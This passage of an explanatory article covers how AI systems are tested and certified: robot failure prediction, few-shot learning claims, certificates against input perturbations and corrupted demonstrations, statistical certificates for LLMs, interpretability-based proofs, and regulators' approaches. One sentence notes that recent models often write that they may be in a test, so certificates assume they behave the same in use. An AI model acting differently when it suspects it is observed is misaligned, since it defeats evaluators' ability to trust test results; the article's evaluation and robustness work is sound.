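4. The software flags the image as unfamiliar if the distance exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the flagged share of ordinary images matches the policy's known failure rate, about 35%.

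The predicted success rate is then

1 − (share of edited images flagged).

If the software flags 60% of the images edited to show blue lighting, the method predicts 40% success under blue light.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 physical trials covering 12 changes of scene. Changing the table's height cut a policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while having a person stand nearby hardly affected it. This difference was hard to guess beforehand, but the method correctly predicted which change would be worse. Across all 12 changes, the rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, and the average errors were 0.10 and 0.19, respectively.

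Majumdar and colleagues describe the average error of 0.19 for the second policy as roughly within the noise of 20 trials per change. That seems generous, since chance alone would produce an average error of only about 0.1, so the predictions were probably off by more than chance would explain. They were still useful for deciding what to test or practise first. After the researchers trained the first policy on about 100 extra demonstrations under each of the three changes with the lowest predicted success rates, its actual success rates under those changes rose by a factor of two to seven.

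The method can't find weaknesses that depend on something a picture doesn't show, such as an object's weight. The edits also changed the lighting without changing the shadows, and an added object sometimes had different shapes in images from different cameras.

### Results from 2026

Recent announcements describe robots that learn from very few demonstrations. Wojciechowska (2026), in *Rewolucja w robotyce?*, reports that GEN-1.5, a model from Generalist AI, attempts a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without changing its weights. *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026), from the robotics news site Le Fil Robotique, describes a model that needs five demonstrations per task. These numbers measure how much teaching a robot received. To judge what it learned, an evaluator needs its success rate on tasks and starting positions that the developer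 did not select for a video.

Some differences are large enough to be clear after few trials. Le Fil Robotique's *De 12 à 200 démonstrations* (2026) describes a test of four methods on picking up an object among distractors and placing it. A method called ACT, trained from scratch, succeeded in 1 of 40 trials after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are about 0.1% to 13% and 80% to 98%, so the extra demonstrations plainly helped. But the test covers only one task and a fixed set of object positions.

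Other reported gains are much less certain. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) says that, after 50 demonstrations, its model removed a bottle cap twice as often as a rival, but the difference was between 4 successes in 10 trials and 2 in 10. If two equally good policies had six successes between them, a policy chosen in advance would have at least four of them 31% of the time.

*Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (2026) reports gains of 8.75 and 11.25 percentage points for two base models on four new combinations of objects and goals. With 80 trials per policy, those gains amount to 7 and 9 extra successes. STEP could not confirm differences of about that size with 100 trials per policy. Gains with both base models are some evidence for the method, but they don't justify the paper's conclusion that it transfers reliably.

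In *One-Shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a single video of a person performing the task raised average success on 26 unseen simulated tasks from 10.5% to 29.5%. This is better evidence of learning across a task family than a high score on one task, although the robot still failed about 70% of the time. *KnowDemo* (2026) reports success rates of 50% to 70% over 20 physical trials per task. It also reports that failures occurred when a microwave or cabinet stood far from its positions in the demonstrations, a detail that may be more useful than the average success rate to someone deciding where to install the robot.

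A robot controlled by a general model may not need the demonstration, like a language model that merely recognises a task. Le Fil Robotique's *Apprentissage robotique en contexte avec des agents VLM* (2026) describes a system in which a model such as GPT-6 Astra proposes the robot's actions, and reports that videos of people raised the system's success rate on a real robot. However, *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites another 2026 experiment in which one demonstration brought no overall gain when a language model controlled the robot directly.

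## What can be certified

A company that relies on a few-shot learner would usually prefer a guarantee to a test score. A *certificate* is a guarantee about a system's behaviour, stated with the conditions under which it holds. Researchers can issue several kinds of certificate for image classifiers and language models, but each guarantees something narrower than competence.

### The parts of a certificate

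Suppose a language model routes complaints using five demonstrations, and it gets 50 randomly chosen complaints right out of 50. The evaluator could then issue this certificate:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System | This version of the model, with these five demonstrations and this harness |
| Property | The complaint goes to the department that an experienced clerk would choose |
| Range of inputs | English complaints, drawn at random from those the shop received this year |
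| Guarantee | The property holds for at least 94.2% of such complaints |
| Confidence | 95% |

Updating the model or replacing a demonstration creates a different system, which the certificate doesn't cover. The certificate also stops applying when the shop starts to receive new kinds of complaints.

A certificate can be invalid if the evaluator chose the system using the same data used to certify it. For example, an evaluator might try ten sets of demonstrations on the same 50 complaints and certify one with a perfect score. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a correction designed for language models that screen out malicious inputs. The developer fixes all N candidate prompts before using the certification data, and allows each one only 1/N of the permitted chance of error. With ten candidates, a 5% chance becomes 0.5% each, and the upper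 limit on the failure rate after 50 right answers rises from 5.8% to 10.1%.

A certificate also depends on the tools used to produce it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of a certificate for how much a system's answers change when software rewords the question. If the software rewords badly, the certified number can be correct but misleading. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (2025) points out that such guarantees limit how often errors occur, not how serious they are. A refund request sent to the wrong desk counts the same as an ignored report of a dangerous toaster.

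The range of inputs is the easiest condition to break without noticing. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tests models that answer a question only if their stated confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise pass it to someone else. The paper looks for thresholds that keep the error rate below 20%. On a set of science questions called ARC, which is unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B was certified to answer 93.3% of the questions, and its actual error rate was 10.8%. The paper then applies thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the 20% limit there, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Some of these thresholds had not been certified on ARC, but even a certificate from ARC would not have covered TruthfulQA.

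Every certificate based on tests also depends on the system behaving the same way in use as it did in the tests. This is harder to take for granted now that recent models often write that they may be in a test.

### Small changes to an image

Some certificates guarantee that a classifier's answer will not change when its input changes slightly. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) presented the first such certificates for few-shot image classifiers. It used prototypical networks, which turn each image into a list of numbers and choose the class whose average list is nearest.

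A tiny change to a photograph can move its list a long way. Pautov and colleagues therefore add random noise to the photograph many times and average the resulting lists. If the noise has standard deviation σ, they proved that changing the photograph by a distance *d* moves this average by at most

d × √(2/π) / σ.

The distance d is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values. To change the answer, an attacker has to move the average across the boundary halfway between the two nearest classes. Let *a* be the distance from the average to the nearest class, *b* the distance to the second nearest, and *c* the distance between the two classes. The boundary is then at a distance of

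(b² − a²) / 2c.

If a = 0.5, b = 0.9 and c = 0.8, the boundary is 0.35 away. With σ = 1, changing the photograph by less than 0.44 cannot alter the answer.

The paper prints this formula with c squared, both in the theorem and in the algorithm, which would raise the guaranteed distance in this example to 0.55. The printed version overstates the guaranteed distance whenever the two classes are less than 1 apart, so if the experiments used it, some of their certificates were wrong. An error in either the proof or the code that implements it can make a certificate unsound.

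Even a correct distance of 0.44 is small. A colour image of 84 × 84 pixels contains 21,168 values. If the values run from 0 to 1 and all change equally, each can change by only 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A second photograph of the same bird would differ from the first by far more than 0.44.

The guarantee is also statistical, because the program can't average over every possible noise pattern. For a task with five classes, the standard settings allow about a 0.6% chance of error per image. The program starts with 1,000 noisy copies of each image and adds more, up to 500,000, until the nearest class is clear. With five labelled images per class, 1.2% to 3.8% of test images were still undecided at 500,000 copies, depending on the dataset and the confidence required.

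Applying the same idea to language models takes a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used it to certify that a system would still detect harmful prompts after an attacker had changed a limited part of the text. This required a million noisy versions of each prompt. Even with only 50 prompts per configuration, the whole set of certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end processors.

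### Corrupted demonstrations

An attacker might instead tamper with the demonstrations. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) describes a classifier that withstands this. For each class, it measures the distance from the test image to every labelled image, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then chooses the class with the lowest average.

Suppose a classifier has to label a photograph of a dog using five labelled images of dogs and five of cats. The photograph's distances to the dog images are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its distances to the cat images are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The classifier discards the smallest and largest distance in each class and averages the rest, which gives 3 for dogs and 8 for cats, so it answers "dog".

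Now suppose an attacker can replace one image in each class. The attacker does the most damage by replacing the nearest dog image with a very distant one and the most distant cat image with a very close one. Among the dog distances, the classifier discards the new one as the largest and 2 as the smallest, which leaves 3, 4 and 5, with an average of 4. The cat distances that remain are 6, 7 and 8, with an average of 7. The answer is still "dog", so no replacement of one image per class can change it. An ordinary average would not give this protection, because a single distance of 1,000 would raise the dog average to about 203.

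| Images replaced per class | Distances discarded at each end | Dog average, at most | Cat average, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

With two distances discarded at each end, only the middle one remains, and the answer stays the same even if the attacker replaces two of the five images. If the attacker can replace three, the corrupted images are the majority and no guarantee is possible. Wang and colleagues also proved that one more replacement than the certificate allows is enough for some attack to produce a wrong answer or a tie. The certificate assumes that nobody has tampered with the test image or the pretrained network that measures the distances.

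Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, improved on FCert by also comparing the test image with the name of each class. They report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier would still get right after the worst permitted attack. With three corrupted examples, this was 92% on a standard set of photographs, compared with 70% for FCert.

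Part of this robustness comes from relying less on the demonstrations. A classifier that ignored them would give the same answer however an attacker changed them, so it would receive a perfect stability certificate without having learned anything from them. A stable answer can also be wrong. If every labelled dog stands on grass and every cat sits on a sofa, the classifier may sort images by background and label a dog on a sofa as a cat, and that answer can be certified as stable just as a correct one can. Certified accuracy would reveal the error only if the test set included such photographs.

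### Prompts from a described distribution

Statistical certificates can address correctness directly. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, replaced the usual fixed list of questions with a program that generates them from a knowledge graph, a database in which links such as "treats" connect items such as drugs and diseases. For each prompt, the program does the following:

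1. It picks a random chain of linked facts, such as one from a person to a place of death and then to a country.
2. It turns the chain into a question, choosing at random among the different names for each item.
3. It supplies passages that contain the facts needed. In a harder version, it also shuffles them and adds a passage about a similar but irrelevant item.
4. It offers several answers, one of which is right.

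The researchers drew 250 prompts for each certificate and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance of a right answer. They certified each model on 50 distributions of general questions and nine of medical ones. The average limits included:

| Model | General | General, with distraction | Medical | Medical, with distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89% | 64–75% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
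| GPT-4o | 80–89% | 62–74% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 43–55% | 27–39% | 80–89% | 70–80% |

Gemini scored 87% on fixed lists of general questions without distraction, but that score would have poorly predicted its performance with distraction. The 95% confidence applies to each certificate separately, so one or two out of 50 may well be wrong.

These models are now old, but the method works on any model that accepts prompts. The published version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026), presents the results as the first formal ranking of such models. The intervals separate Gemini from the small Llama model but not from GPT-4o. The ranking also applies only to the distributions the researchers described. Unlike real users' questions, the researchers' general questions all start from items with unusually many connections and are equally likely to use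 chains of each permitted length.

A system can have a high certified average and still fail on every input in some group. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) states this limit for its own certificates, which cover average behaviour, not the worst case.

Later work has made such distributions easier to describe and has applied them to more kinds of system. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, built a programming language for describing them and used it to certify that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gives safe driving advice at most 10% of the time in scenes with a right turn in the rain. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) certifies limits on the success rate of four models of 4 to 14 billion parameters that choose among software tools. When tools designed to distract the models were added, the upper limit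 fell below the lower limit without them.

A language model can also give a safe answer to a prompt once and an unsafe answer the next time. *BEAVER* (2025) therefore calculates firm limits on the probability of a forbidden answer to each prompt, then samples prompts in the usual way. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in a distribution designed to extract private information were risky for each of five models. Simple sampling cannot certify danger in this way when it finds no failures, because the lower limit on the chance of harm is then zero (*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2026).

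None of these certificates measures learning from demonstrations. To certify a few-shot learner, the program would have to generate a new task each time, with fresh demonstrations and one test case. After 299 successes in a row, the evaluator could certify a failure rate below 1% across the task family. That would come closer to certifying competence than anything else in this section, but it would work only for task families that a program can generate, which include arithmetic rules but probably not the private routing rules of real companies.

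### Proofs from inside the network

A proof about a network can cover every input without sampling. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer and about 8,300 weights.

There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. This proves the exact accuracy, but the work grows exponentially with the length of the input. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on how the network operates. They found that it gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, then copies the number with the most weight. The order in which the numbers appear hardly matters.

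A proof can use this to check far fewer cases. It has to consider the largest number, the last number and one other, instead of every combination of four. Wherever the explanation doesn't account for part of the network's behaviour, the proof assumes the worst possible effect. The average results across the 151 networks were:

| Proof | Computing steps | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | at least 99.9% |
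| Check combinations of up to three numbers | 2²⁵ | at least 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | at least 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer steps than the first, and its proved accuracy is less than five points lower. The third takes 16 times fewer steps than the second, but its proved accuracy is another 25 points lower. The networks are equally accurate in all three rows. The proved accuracy falls because the worst-case assumptions add up, although the unexplained effects are small in practice and seldom all act in the same direction. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle, and it gets worse as networks gain more parts.

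Progress since then has been limited. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), such proofs still work only on small models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build them, in principle, from features that software finds automatically in a network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reached the scale of GPT-2, but only after the researchers removed a standard component and replaced some of the network's attention heads with programs. They then verified the part that closes quotation marks, for a list of 1,280 prompts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with pretrained transformers and extends a finding about one input to all inputs within a small distance of it. Neither of the last two results covers a model's whole behaviour.

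A proof of accuracy also needs an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for choosing the right department for a complaint. If a task has such a definition, it may be easier to have the few-shot learner write a program and prove that the program is correct.

### What official bodies ask for

Regulators have to decide whether to approve systems that nobody can certify in any of these ways. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls its approach *learning assurance*. In its March 2024 guidance, the agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and provide evidence that the model generalises and remains stable within them. The guidance covers only models that are frozen at approval, which excludes systems that keep learning in service. In late 2025 the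 agency proposed similar formal specifications.

A language model that learns from its prompt fits this approach poorly, because its weights stay frozen while its task changes. It could arguably avoid the exclusion of systems that learn in service. But its developer would still have to define the operating conditions in advance, and couldn't do so for tasks that users haven't invented yet.

The US Food and Drug Administration can approve some changes to medical software before the manufacturer makes them. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* that describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The software has to stay within its intended use. A manufacturer could plan to adapt scan-reading software to a new type of scanner, perhaps using a few examples from each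 hospital, but the plan could not let doctors teach the software to recognise any disease they liked.

In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published draft voluntary practices for testing language models on benchmarks. Evaluators who follow them define what they want to measure, document how they ran the test and report the uncertainty. This would prevent many of the errors described earlier and improve test reports, but NIST doesn't approve products, and following the practices wouldn't give anyone permission to use a system on new tasks.

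Of the three, only the American medical rules let a system change after approval, and they cover changes the manufacturer has described beforehand. None of the three offers a way to approve a general ability to learn new tasks.

### Predicting success on new tasks

When no certificate covers a task, an evaluator can still try to predict whether a system will succeed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does this by comparing what the task demands with what the system has managed before. The method's 18 scales include quantitative reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and the ability to learn concepts and form abstractions. *Scales++* (2025) explains that GPT-4o rates every test question from 0 to 5 on each scale, following a written description of the levels.

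The ratings can distinguish between two systems with the same score. Suppose both get 70% on a benchmark, but one fails mostly on questions that require a lot of quantitative reasoning and the other on questions that require specialist knowledge. For a new task rated 4 on reasoning and 1 on knowledge, the second system is the better choice. To automate such predictions, the researchers train a separate program, an *assessor*, on the ratings and the system's past results. They use it on new questions from familiar benchmarks and on new tasks and benchmarks.

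Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, put the accuracy of these predictions at about 88% for GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model. This number is hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeeded. If a system gets 80% of questions right, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. An evaluator using an assessor for few-shot tasks should also check its predictions on those tasks, with the demonstrations included.

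Ability profiles work best when systems fail because a task is too demanding, and are less likely to predict failures caused by shortcuts. For example, a complaint about a late $40 parcel would get low demand ratings on every scale, so an assessor would probably predict success, even for a system that sends every complaint mentioning money to the billing department.
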